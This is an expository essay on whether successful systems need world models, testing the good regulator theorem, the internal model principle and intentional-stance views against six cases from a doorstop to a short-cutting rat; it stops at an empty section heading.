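# Trivial world models and the minimal conditions for representation

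## The question and six simple systems to test it on

A world model is an internal stand-in for part of a system's surroundings. A robot that plans its route on a stored floor plan uses one, and so does a chess player who thinks a few moves ahead. Psychologists, philosophers, control engineers and AI researchers appeal to world models to explain how a system can act well in a situation it cannot fully see.

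Does a system that acts successfully always have such a model, even a trivial one? If not, what is the least it needs? Some people answer yes to the first question on mathematical grounds. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem about regulators (systems that keep some quantity within an acceptable range) and concluded from it that every good regulator must have a model. Taken at face value, that includes a thermostat. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) presents a newer theorem that applies even to a doorstop, but adds that some models are trivial. A model is trivial if it satisfies a formal definition but gives no information about how the system tracks its surroundings. Other theorists deny that a thermostat models anything, and some of them say the same about much animal behaviour.

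### Craik's small-scale model

Much of the modern idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought predicts events in three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and then translates the result back into outside events, as an engineer does when building a bridge from a design. Machines could already do this. Kelvin's tide predictor uses pulleys on levers to add together oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the water does at a given place. Although the predictor looks nothing like the sea, it fits Craik's definition of a model, which is any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. This means only that the system works in the same way as the process in the respects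 that matter at the moment.

He then suggested that nervous systems do the same. An organism that carries in its head a small-scale model of the world, and "of its own possible actions", can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to a danger before it arrives. The advantage of a model is practical. Shipbuilders, for example, tested a model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because it was cheaper than testing at sea. Craik also expected every model to break down somewhere, since it differs from its target and will have properties that the target lacks.

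If a model can break down, we can ask whether it is right. This connects models to representations, which are states that stand for something and can be assessed as accurate or inaccurate. A tide table is wrong if it puts high water at noon when it comes at two o'clock. Wet sand also carries information about the tide, but nobody would call the sand mistaken. A thermostat is a harder case. If someone holds a candle under it in a freezing room, the heater turns off. Has the thermostat got the room's temperature wrong, or has it responded correctly to the air around it? Much of the disagreement about models is about questions like this.

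### Six test systems

Six systems will serve as test cases, and each position will have to give its verdict on all of them.

A doorstop holds a door open just by being in place. It has no moving parts, and nothing in it changes when the wind picks up or the door pushes harder.

A two-state thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the air warms. Below a set temperature the strip closes a circuit and the heater runs; above it the circuit opens and the heater stops.

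Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed while the load on it changes. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food without sensing which way the food lies. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, it swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then swims again; if the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, the cell suppresses tumbling and the run lasts longer. It detects the rise by comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, using chemical tags (methyl groups) on its receptors as a short-term memory. The result is a random walk biased up the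 gradient. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* contrasts this comparison over time with the other basic strategy, in which a cell compares the concentrations at its front and back.

A lookup table plays noughts and crosses from a stored list that pairs every possible sequence of moves with a reply. The program finds the row that matches the moves so far and prints the reply. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a similar example, a table that perfectly predicts the next state of the board from the moves so far.

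The last system is a rat that has learned a roundabout route to food. When it finds that route blocked, it picks an unfamiliar short cut that leads straight to where the food was.

The rat comes from a contested experiment, reported by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. They had 56 rats make five runs each to a food box, across a round table and then along a route with three right-angled turns. On the test day they blocked the route and set out a fan of new paths. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took the one that ended four inches from the old entrance to the food box. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the route they had practised. The one lamp in the room stood just behind the food, so a critic could object that the rats simply ran towards the light. Tolman and his co-authors replied that only five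 rats took the two neighbouring paths, where the light looked nearly the same.

The result has not held up well. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) collected 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, including the original, and found short-cutting above chance in only 17%. In 32% of the experiments the subjects favoured paths next to the training route, and in 26% they had no preference. One of the few successes rested on four blind rats, and in others the subjects were people who were steering by a visual cue. The lamp rarely explains the remaining results, though, and Duvelle and Grieves find no single flaw in the original method that accounts for the difference. There is also a dispute over what Edward Tolman meant by the "cognitive map" that he later credited to his rats. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that he was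 continuing a quarrel among behaviourists rather than offering an early theory of inner representation. So it is safest to treat the rat as a hypothetical case, and ask what must be going on inside an animal that takes the short cut for some reason other than heading for a lamp.

### What kind of model, and whose?

People who disagree about whether a thermostat has a model often mean different things by "model". One difference is whether the model represents the present or how things change. A state model represents only the present, such as where the food is or that the board has a cross in the middle. A transition model specifies what follows from each state and action. Machine-learning researchers write it as a probability distribution, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes. Craik's organism, which tries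 out possible actions in its head, needs a transition model. A system could have a good state model and no transition model, like a visitor who can find "you are here" on a building plan but doesn't know what the lift buttons do.

Neither kind appears in the usual definition of a policy, the rule by which an agent acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations and actions $h_t$ and a task $g$ to a distribution over actions, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$. The formula has no term for the state of the world or for how the world changes. The noughts-and-crosses table is a policy in this sense. But Zhu also says policies can be viewed as implicitly containing a model, since acting well often requires capturing something about the environment.

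World models can therefore be explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a component that somebody can point to. In model-based reinforcement learning, according to Li and colleagues, the designers either supply the model or specify the module that learns it. An implicit model is one that researchers have to look for in a system that nobody built around a model. Li and colleagues cite reports of map-like activity inside navigation agents that had learned by trial and error, without any model component. Claims about implicit models are the ones that need a careful definition, because the evidence for them depends on what the researcher counts as finding one.

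Being a model is also different from having one. The tide predictor is a model of the tides because it works as they do, while a harbour master who consults it has a model of the tides, as would an animal with internal states about the water. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary on a mathematical theory of how systems maintain themselves, argues that an outside observer can describe Watt's governor as being a model of its environment, but that this is not the same as the governor having a model and using it to draw inferences. Philosophers dispute whether the governor is a model at all. On the commentary's account, brains that work by reducing their own prediction errors are better described as having models, and the claim that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to predictions that nobody would have made without it.

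Resemblance alone would not pass that test. It is also symmetric, so if the toy ship works like the liner, the liner works like the toy ship. Craik noticed this and said we call one of them the model only because it is cheaper, faster and more convenient.

A model of a system may belong to the people who study or design it and not to the system itself. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* reports that some models of the chemistry inside *E. coli* use 158 differential equations, while one or two are often enough for the signalling that governs its swimming. Biologists use these equations to describe the bacterium, but the equations don't show whether the bacterium has a model of its food. Similarly, the engineer who designed the thermostat knew that heaters warm rooms, and the device works partly because of that knowledge, but it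 doesn't follow that the knowledge is in the device.

### An unsettled term in machine learning

AI researchers build things they call world models, but they haven't agreed on what the term means. The definitions of the last two years differ on points that matter here.

Li and colleagues require only a state model. They say a neural network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activity gives a simplified picture of the current state of the world, and they add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They leave the effects of actions to future work. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define the term as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on what an agent does. A network that tracked the present perfectly but predicted nothing could meet the first definition but would fail the second. Zhu defines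 a world model more broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's "structure, state, or dynamics" that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Because any one of the three is enough, this definition covers both state models and transition models. Like Zidan and colleagues, Zhu requires the representation to be learned, whereas Li and colleagues make learning a separate condition.

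*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with limited computing power. It distinguishes researchers who want world models mainly for understanding the present situation from those who want them for predicting the future, and puts understanding first. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how confusion over the term affects research. A computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its video frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so both can report progress without being able to compare their results.

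*WorldFoundry* (2026), the newest of these papers, still treats the problem as open, listing "the absence of a precise and shared conceptual foundation" as a fundamental obstacle to research on generative world models. Researchers usually define world models by three probability distributions: one for the next state given the present state and action, one for what the agent observes in a given state, and one for the reward. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) objects that many tasks satisfy these formulas without doing what a world model is for, an objection central to the question about trivial models.

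### Too loose or too strict

It is easy to write a definition that everything satisfies. Craik noticed that nature is full of processes that run in parallel, such as the emptying of a pool and the discharge of a cat's electrified fur. If shared structure were enough to make one thing a model of another, the pool would be a model of the cat, but calling it one would not help anyone understand the pool. Li and colleagues run into the same problem with neural networks. If any function can be used to read the "model" off a network's activity, and any output counts as a picture of the world, then every network has a world model.

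Tightening the definition also has a drawback, as the work of Tolman and colleagues in 1946 shows. They started from an older definition, under which a rat expects food at a certain place if, roughly, it runs down a path it has learned to the food when hungry. They rejected this definition because any trained habit would count as an expectation, so their theory would differ only in vocabulary from that of their opponents, who held that rats learn responses to stimuli. Under their new definition, the rat expects food at that place if it takes the path that points straight there when the old path is blocked.

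The definition has content because an animal can fail the short-cut test. But Tolman and his co-authors saw 34 of their 53 rats fail it, and most of the subjects in the experiments that followed failed too. Those rats may still have had some idea where the food had been. The researchers thought they only needed a few more days of training. Neuroscientists have also found cells in and near the rat's hippocampus whose firing depends on where the animal is, which is further evidence that rats keep track of places. Under a definition that required the short cut, a rat whose cells of this kind worked normally would not count as having a model if it chose the wrong path.

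## Must every good controller be a model?

The strongest argument that success requires a model comes from control theory. Suppose the right response to a disturbance depends on which disturbance it is. A regulator that always responds correctly must then act differently in different cases, so anyone who knows how it works can learn something about the disturbance by watching it. Conant and Ashby (1970) developed this idea into a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Until then, engineers had regarded making a model as one option among several when they designed a regulator. Conant and Ashby argued that it was necessary, and that a brain that keeps its owner alive must likewise form models of its environment as it learns.

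### Conant and Ashby's theorem

One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle of approach, the wind direction and the hunter's posture can all vary. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird and the gun are the system, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. In general, the system is in some state $s$, the regulator takes an action $r$, and the two together determine the outcome, $z = \psi(r, s)$. Each state occurs with a fixed probability $p(s)$. The probabilities $p(r \mid s)$ of taking each action in each state completely describe the regulator's behaviour.

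Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower $H(Z)$. They preferred entropy to the usual measures of error because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

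The proof has two steps. The first shows that in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state it sometimes takes action $r_1$ and sometimes $r_2$, with different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator favoured the action that leads to it, that outcome would become more common and the other rarer. This always lowers the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal.

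Any randomness left in the regulator therefore makes no difference to the outcome. For each state, we can keep one of the actions the regulator takes and drop the others without changing $H(Z)$. The regulator's action is then a function of the state, $r = h(s)$. Conant and Ashby called this the simplest optimal regulator. They said it is a model of the system because its actions are just the system's states mapped by $h$.

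Suppose four disturbances, numbered 1 to 4, occur equally often and serve as the states of the system. The regulator can push, which keeps a machine steady if the disturbance is odd, or pull, which keeps it steady if the disturbance is even. The wrong action makes the machine shake. If the regulator always acts correctly, the entropy of the outcome is zero. If it tossed a coin whenever disturbance 4 came up, the machine would shake one time in eight and the entropy would be about 0.54 bits. If it always pushed, the machine would shake half the time and the entropy would be 1 bit, the worst possible with two outcomes.

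The successful regulator pushes in response to disturbances 1 and 3 and pulls in response to 2 and 4, so it groups the four states into two. Someone who sees it push can tell that the disturbance is odd, but not whether it is 1 or 3. The regulator is therefore a coarse state model, but not a transition model, because the example doesn't cover which disturbance comes next.

Now suppose that pushing keeps the machine steady whatever the disturbance, while pulling makes it fail in a different way each time. The simplest optimal regulator always pushes. The function $h$ sends all four states to a single action, so we can't learn anything about the disturbance by watching the regulator. The theorem still holds, so by Conant and Ashby's standard this regulator is a model too. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) mentions the same possibility and concludes that it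 isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, as *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* also notes. The theorem covers only optimal regulators without needless randomness. Conant and Ashby admitted other regulators could be just as successful, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. The theorem also doesn't cover regulators that are good but not optimal, which presumably includes most real ones.

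The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that Conant and Ashby start with a regulator that learns about disturbances in some way, but then prove their theorem for one that responds directly to the state of the system. If the regulator is given the state, even a device that copies its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system is.

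Another objection is that judging regulators by entropy rewards consistency rather than success. In the first version of the example, a regulator that pulled for odd disturbances and pushed for even ones would make the machine shake every time. The outcome would have zero entropy, so this regulator would be as "good" as the one that keeps the machine steady. *A Straightforward Explanation* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. I don't think this objection is fatal, and neither does Wentworth. He replies that we can choose which variable's entropy to minimise, and that with a suitable choice, minimising entropy is equivalent to maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes). But he concedes that the original proof doesn't work for the variable he constructs.

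The mathematician John Baez had trouble working out what the theorem was. In a 2016 blog post, quoted in a comment on Wentworth's post, he complained that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and don't clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. He proved his own version of what he took to be the central idea.

The biggest problem is that "model" means so little here. Conant and Ashby considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, then a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, then a subway map, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They admitted that they could seemingly make their title true just by adjusting the definitions. They believed their own definition was natural enough to avoid this charge, but it requires only that the action be a function of the state.

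Readers still take the theorem to prove more than this. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes good regulation in terms of one-to-one mappings between regulator and system, and proposes it as a basis for world models in AI. The theorem doesn't guarantee a one-to-one mapping. The regulator that groups four disturbances into two doesn't have one, and neither does the regulator that always pushes.

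### When a regulator has to keep a model inside it

Wentworth's repair starts by dropping the assumption of perfect information. The regulator instead receives evidence $x$, such as a sensor reading, which makes some states more likely than others. The probability of state $s$ given this evidence is $P(s \mid x)$. If two readings lead to the same probabilities, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases, so if it maximises expected utility without needless variation, it will take the same action. Its action therefore depends on the evidence only through the probabilities.

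This shows that the regulator acts as if it had worked out how likely each state is, but not that anything inside it did so. A stored list pairing each reading with the right action would produce the same behavior without working out those likelihoods.

To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a delay and a shortage of memory. The evidence $x$ arrives first, and the regulator keeps only a summary of it, $M(x)$. Later a second input $y$ arrives and determines the task. The regulator must then act using only $M(x)$ and $y$. Wentworth gives four conditions under which the summary deserves to be called a model:

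1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep the early part until it acts.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The tasks vary enough. Whenever two readings give different probabilities over the states, at least one possible task calls for different behaviour.

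Under these conditions, $M(x) = M(x')$ exactly when $P(s \mid x) = P(s \mid x')$. The summaries must differ when the probabilities differ, because some task might require different behaviour. If the probabilities are the same, no task will require different behaviour, so storing a difference would waste memory. The summary is therefore equivalent to the regulator's probabilities over the states.

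Suppose a screen tells the regulator which of the four disturbances is coming, in a colour that varies at random, and the regulator learns its task a minute later. If the task always depends on whether the disturbance's number is odd or even, one bit of memory is enough. If it might instead depend on whether the number is greater than two, the regulator has to remember both facts, which together identify the disturbance. It can forget the colour in either case. With unreliable readings, the tasks have to vary even more. A reading that makes an odd disturbance 60% likely and one that makes it 90% likely both favour pushing in the original task. The regulator needs to tell them apart only if some task has uneven stakes, so that pushing is worthwhile at 90% but not at 60%.

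This is a much better argument for models than the original theorem, because it explains what makes a model necessary. A regulator must keep more information when its job isn't fixed in advance, because it can't discard everything irrelevant to a single job. In the discussion of his post, readers applied the idea to neural networks, treating the training data as the early evidence, the network's weights as the summary and each new input as the task. Wentworth agreed with the outline but said that any particular network would need careful setting up. A network with spare capacity would violate the third condition, since it could memorise its training data.

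The result also leaves open how the regulator stores the summary. An arbitrary code would work as well as a map whose parts are arranged like the parts of the system. Wentworth said at the time that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby's theorem does not address change over time. A reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) objected that a regulator should keep something near constant over time. The internal model principle, a result from control engineering, does address change. It goes back to Francis and Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976). People often summarise it as saying that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, although a tutorial, *The Internal Model Principle*, warns that every word of this needs a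 footnote. The model is a transition model, meaning that part of the controller changes by the same law as the disturbance it has to cancel.

Conant and Ashby called feedback a primitive method, because a controller that responds to errors has to wait for an error to happen. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat when the cow's blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby concluded that feedback can never remove all variation. This is true just after a disturbance, but a feedback controller with the right internal state can then bring the error back to zero and hold it there.

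Take a quantity $x$ that should be zero, such as the difference between a room's temperature and its target. Let $u$ be the controller's output and $d$ a constant disturbance:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + d$$

This equation describes the plant, which is what engineers call the thing under control. The first controller to try has no memory and pushes back in proportion to the error, $u = -9x$. With $d = 3$, the plant settles where $-x - 9x + 3 = 0$, which gives $x = 0.3$. A stronger response would shrink the error but never remove it, because this controller pushes only while there is an error.

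An integral controller adds up the error over time and pushes back in proportion to the total:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = x, \qquad u = -z$$

The total $z$ stops changing only when $x = 0$. The plant equation then becomes $0 = -z + 3$, so $z = 3$. The system approaches this point from any starting position, with oscillations that die away. If the disturbance later jumps to 5, $x$ leaves zero for a while and $z$ settles at 5. The controller's state ends up equal to the disturbance, even though the controller receives only the error.

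The match also extends to how the two change. A constant disturbance stays where it is, and so does $z$ when the error is zero. This is why the same controller fails against a disturbance that rises and falls like a sine wave. To cancel the wave exactly, $z$ would have to keep moving while $x$ stayed at zero, but $z$ moves only when $x$ isn't zero. The cure is to build in an oscillator of the same frequency $\omega$:

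$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = z_2, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = -\omega^2 z_1 + x, \qquad u = -z_2$$

Even when the error is zero, this controller keeps oscillating at frequency $\omega$. Feedback adjusts the height and timing of the oscillation until it cancels the disturbance. The designer has to know the frequency in advance but not the height or timing, so the designer supplies the transition model and feedback supplies the current state.

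Wonham (2018) presents the principle as an answer to whether perfect tracking requires error feedback and whether it requires an internal model. He claims that perfect tracking requires both for a very general class of systems, not only for the linear equations used here.

At most, $z$ models the total disturbance. It settles at 3 whether the disturbance comes from one source of size 3 or from two sources of sizes 1 and 2. Similarly, the state of an integral controller heating a room matches the total heat loss but doesn't distinguish the draught from the open window. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, report that Wonham called the environment in his theory a "convenient fiction" for specifying which disturbances the controller should cancel.

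### Integral feedback in a bacterium

*E. coli* has a controller of this kind. When the concentration of an attractant rises and stays at its new level, the cell tumbles less for a while, then returns to its usual rate, which biologists call adaptation. Yi and colleagues explained it as integral feedback in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis through Integral Feedback Control* (2000).

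Attractant lowers the receptors' activity, methyl groups raise it, and low activity suppresses tumbling. In a simplified version, let $L$ be the effect of the attractant, $m$ the effect of the methyl groups, and $e = m - L$ the difference between the activity and its normal level. The cell adds methyl groups when activity is too low and removes them when it is too high, so $dm/dt = -ke$, where $k$ sets the speed. If $L$ jumps from 2 to 5, activity drops by 3 and the cell swims straight for longer. Then $m$ climbs from 2 to 5 and activity returns to normal, whatever the value of $k$. The methylation level now matches the background concentration, just as $z$ matched the disturbance.

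The cell's internal model covers only constant backgrounds, and this limitation is useful. When the cell swims up a steady gradient, $L$ rises at some rate $g$ and $m$ lags behind. The activity settles at $e = -g/k$, below normal by an amount proportional to the steepness of the gradient, so the cell keeps tumbling less while conditions improve. A better regulator, with a transition model that included steady rises, would cancel this signal too, and the cell could no longer follow the gradient to food.

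### What the internal model principle assumes

The principle depends heavily on its assumptions. Baltieri and colleagues identify four of them in their reconstruction of Hepburn and Wonham's version.

1. The world divides into an environment, a plant and a controller. The environment affects the plant, but nothing affects the environment. The controller receives the full state of the plant.
2. The controller succeeds. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters the target states and stays there.
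3. Once the system is in the target states, the controller runs by itself, without depending on what the plant does.
4. Once regulation has succeeded, the state of the environment fixes the state of everything else. Each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

The integral controller meets the last two assumptions. When $x = 0$, the plant doesn't change $z$, and $d = 3$ goes with only one combination, $x = 0$ and $z = 3$. Many other controllers don't meet them. Baltieri and colleagues call the third assumption quite strong. If there is noise and the target is a range with some margin for error, the controller has to keep reacting to stay inside the range, so it never runs by itself. They find the fourth assumption hard to motivate in practice.

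These two assumptions do most of the work. For Baltieri and colleagues, a model is a homomorphism, a map from one system to another, usually simpler, that preserves how states lead to later states. If $F$ moves the whole system forward one step, $G$ moves the controller forward one step and $\mu$ picks out the controller's part of a state, then

$$\mu(F(x)) = G(\mu(x))$$

The equation makes sense only if the controller has its own rule $G$ that needs no input, which the third assumption provides. The first three assumptions are enough to show that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. We need the fourth to conclude that it models the environment alone, as the principle's name suggests.

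The definition still allows very simple controllers. If the controller has only one state, $\mu$ maps everything to that state and the equation holds automatically.

### Verdicts on the six systems

If regulation requires a model, then a doorstop that counts as a regulator is also a model. It does the same thing whatever the wind does, like a regulator that always pushes, so its image of its surroundings has only one state. Someone who holds that regulation requires a model can accept this result, but a one-state image carries no information about the wind.

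The thermostat and Watt's governor both fit Conant and Ashby's idea of a model, since the heater's setting is a function of the temperature and the valve's opening is a function of the engine's speed. Each would have a state model, though the thermostat's would distinguish only "too cold" from "warm enough". Strictly, the theorem applies only if the devices are optimal, and Wentworth remarks that its content is trivial for feedback control anyway. The internal model principle, by contrast, doesn't imply that either device has a model. The thermostat never stops reacting to the room, which violates the third assumption. The simple governor resembles the controller with no memory. Under a heavier load the engine runs slightly slower for as long as the load lasts, and no part of the governor stores the size of the load.

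*E. coli* is the best case for this view. Its methylation level tracks the background concentration and stays constant when the background does, so the bacterium has a state model and a very simple transition model.

The noughts-and-crosses table is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense if its reply depends only on the position on the board. But different orders of play can lead to the same position, and the table could list a different, equally good reply for each order. Conant and Ashby would call such a table unnecessarily complex. In either case, Wentworth's argument doesn't show that the table has an inner model, because the table receives the full list of moves every time and doesn't need to save memory.

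The situation of the rat that takes the short cut is close to the one Wentworth describes. The rat explores first and finds out later which path is blocked, so it has to remember something about where the food is that doesn't depend on the old route, and that memory would be a state model. But one blocked path is only one task. Wentworth's conditions would imply that the rat keeps anything like a full set of probabilities about its surroundings only if it had to cope with many different tasks.

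## Models as an observer's attribution

Conant and Ashby looked for the model in what a regulator does, and control engineers look for it in the regulator's inner workings. The model could also lie in an observer's description of the regulator. On this view, someone who says a thermostat has a model of the room is choosing a way to describe the thermostat. We can then ask whether the description fits, whether other descriptions fit equally well, and whether any of them is useful.

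### McCarthy's thermostat and Searle's objection

The computer scientist John McCarthy claimed that even thermostats have beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it the beliefs that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK, along with the goal that the room should be OK. He didn't think that the thermostat understood the concept "too cold", or that it had an opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo.

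McCarthy called an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat adds little to our understanding of it. But the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though different thermostats measure temperature in different ways.

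Attributing beliefs to a machine can also help diagnose faults. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller was trying to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

McCarthy thought the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be reasonably consistent, change in response to observations and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. Among ascriptions that explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with the fewest beliefs. Under this last rule, we ascribe no beliefs to a stone, because it does nothing that needs explaining. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Nobody can prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the message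 is very short. He expected the same to be true of beliefs in systems of practical interest. A thermostat, however, has so few states that more than one set of beliefs may fit it, as with a very short message.

The philosopher John Searle thought the claim was absurd. In his 1984 lectures *Minds, Brains and Science*, he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers (Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024, reprints the passage). His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that a person could carry out all the steps of a program without having the mental states that the program is supposed to produce. He concludes that running a program can't be what gives a system thoughts about the world. Any mechanism that has such thoughts must, in his view, have causal powers equal to those of the brain, and a strip of bent metal presumably lacks them.

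McCarthy and Searle were to some extent answering different questions. McCarthy asked when it is informative to describe a machine as having beliefs, while Searle asked what physically produces a belief. Searle could agree that McCarthy's description was useful for finding the stuck valve and still deny that the thermostat believed anything.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the informative description a larger role. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup, the design stance when we assume it will work as its designer intended, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer can't trace its circuits, but can assume it wants to win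 and will notice an undefended queen.

Dennett called anything that we can successfully predict in this way an intentional system. In a passage that *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) reproduces, he adds that his definition requires only that we can explain and predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that the system really has them. The paper concludes that meeting this definition is necessary but not sufficient for being a true believer.

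On this account, the intentional stance is worth taking only when it gives us something the other stances don't, as it does with a chess computer but not with a doorstop. We choose whether to take the stance, but whether it works depends on the system. In the terms of Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns", the regularities that make an interpretation possible are really there in the system.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, keep the idea of a stance but use a mathematical test of consistency instead of asking which stance predicts best. They ask whether a system's physical changes are consistent with those of a rational agent that has particular beliefs and goals. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't fully observe the state of the world.) Once we specify the system, the beliefs and the goals, the answer is either yes or no. But consistency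 is a weaker requirement than predictive success, since a description can be consistent without telling us anything new.

### The 2025 theorem

Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci use this test in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. They don't need Conant and Ashby's restriction to the simplest optimal regulators, or the strong assumptions of the internal model principle.

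Time passes in steps. The agent is in some state $x$ and takes an action $r(x)$. The environment is in some state $y$. It responds to the action by moving to a new state $y'$ and producing a sensor reading $s$, according to a rule $e$. The agent then uses the reading to move to its own next state, $u(x,s)$. Together, the agent and environment change as follows:

$$(x, y) \;\to\; (u(x,s),\; y'), \qquad \text{where } (y', s) = e(y, r(x))$$

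The good set $G$ contains every pair $(x,y)$ that the observer counts as success. A pair includes the agent's own state, so success could mean that a thermostat keeps a room warm or that an animal keeps its own body warm.

A regulating set $R$ is a non-empty collection of pairs in $G$ such that a system that starts in $R$ never leaves it. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists. A good regulator can still fail from some starting points, and it doesn't have to be the best regulator possible.

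A belief map $\psi$ assigns to each agent state $x$ the set $\psi(x)$ of environment states that the observer says the agent believes possible. The agent is certain if the set has one member, and knows nothing about which state the environment is in if the set contains every environment state.

The beliefs also have to change sensibly. Imagine a person who knows only that the environment's state is somewhere in a set $B$. She takes action $a$ and gets reading $s$. If she knows how the environment works, she can narrow down its new state to

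$$\text{update}(B, a, s) = \{\, y' : e(y,a) = (y', s) \text{ for some } y \in B \,\}$$

She is allowed to forget some of what she has learned, so she may end up with a larger set than this one. But she can't rule out anything that is still possible. The belief map is consistent if the agent's beliefs follow the same rule for every state $x$ and every reading $s$:

$$\text{update}(\psi(x), r(x), s) \subseteq \psi(u(x,s))$$

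The belief map is a state model. The rule $e$ is a transition model, but the observer supplies it, and nothing inside the agent has to calculate it. The observer can also use an imaginary environment with a different rule, so the definition allows the agent to have false beliefs about how the world works.

### Why the theorem is true

Start with a regulating set $R$ and define the agent's beliefs by

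$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}$$

When the agent is in state $x$, it believes that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $x$.

To check that these beliefs are consistent, take any environment state $y$ in $\psi(x)$. The pair $(x,y)$ is in $R$, and the system never leaves $R$, so the next pair, $(u(x,s), y')$, is also in $R$. By the definition of $\psi$, $y'$ is then in $\psi(u(x,s))$. Every state that our imaginary person would still consider possible after reading $s$ is such a $y'$ for some $y$ in $\psi(x)$, so the agent's next belief includes all of them. The argument also works in reverse, so any consistent belief map about the real environment corresponds to a set of pairs that the system never leaves.

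Similarly, when the agent is in state $x$, its goal is met if the environment's state is in $\phi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in G \,\}$. Since $R$ lies inside $G$, every state in $\psi(x)$ is also in $\phi(x)$. The observer can therefore describe the agent as believing that its goal is met, and as acting in a way that it can expect to keep the goal met.

The proof is short because the definitions already contain most of the result. The paper acknowledges that the belief map and the goal map are just $R$ and $G$ "in disguise".

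### One thermostat, nine sets of beliefs

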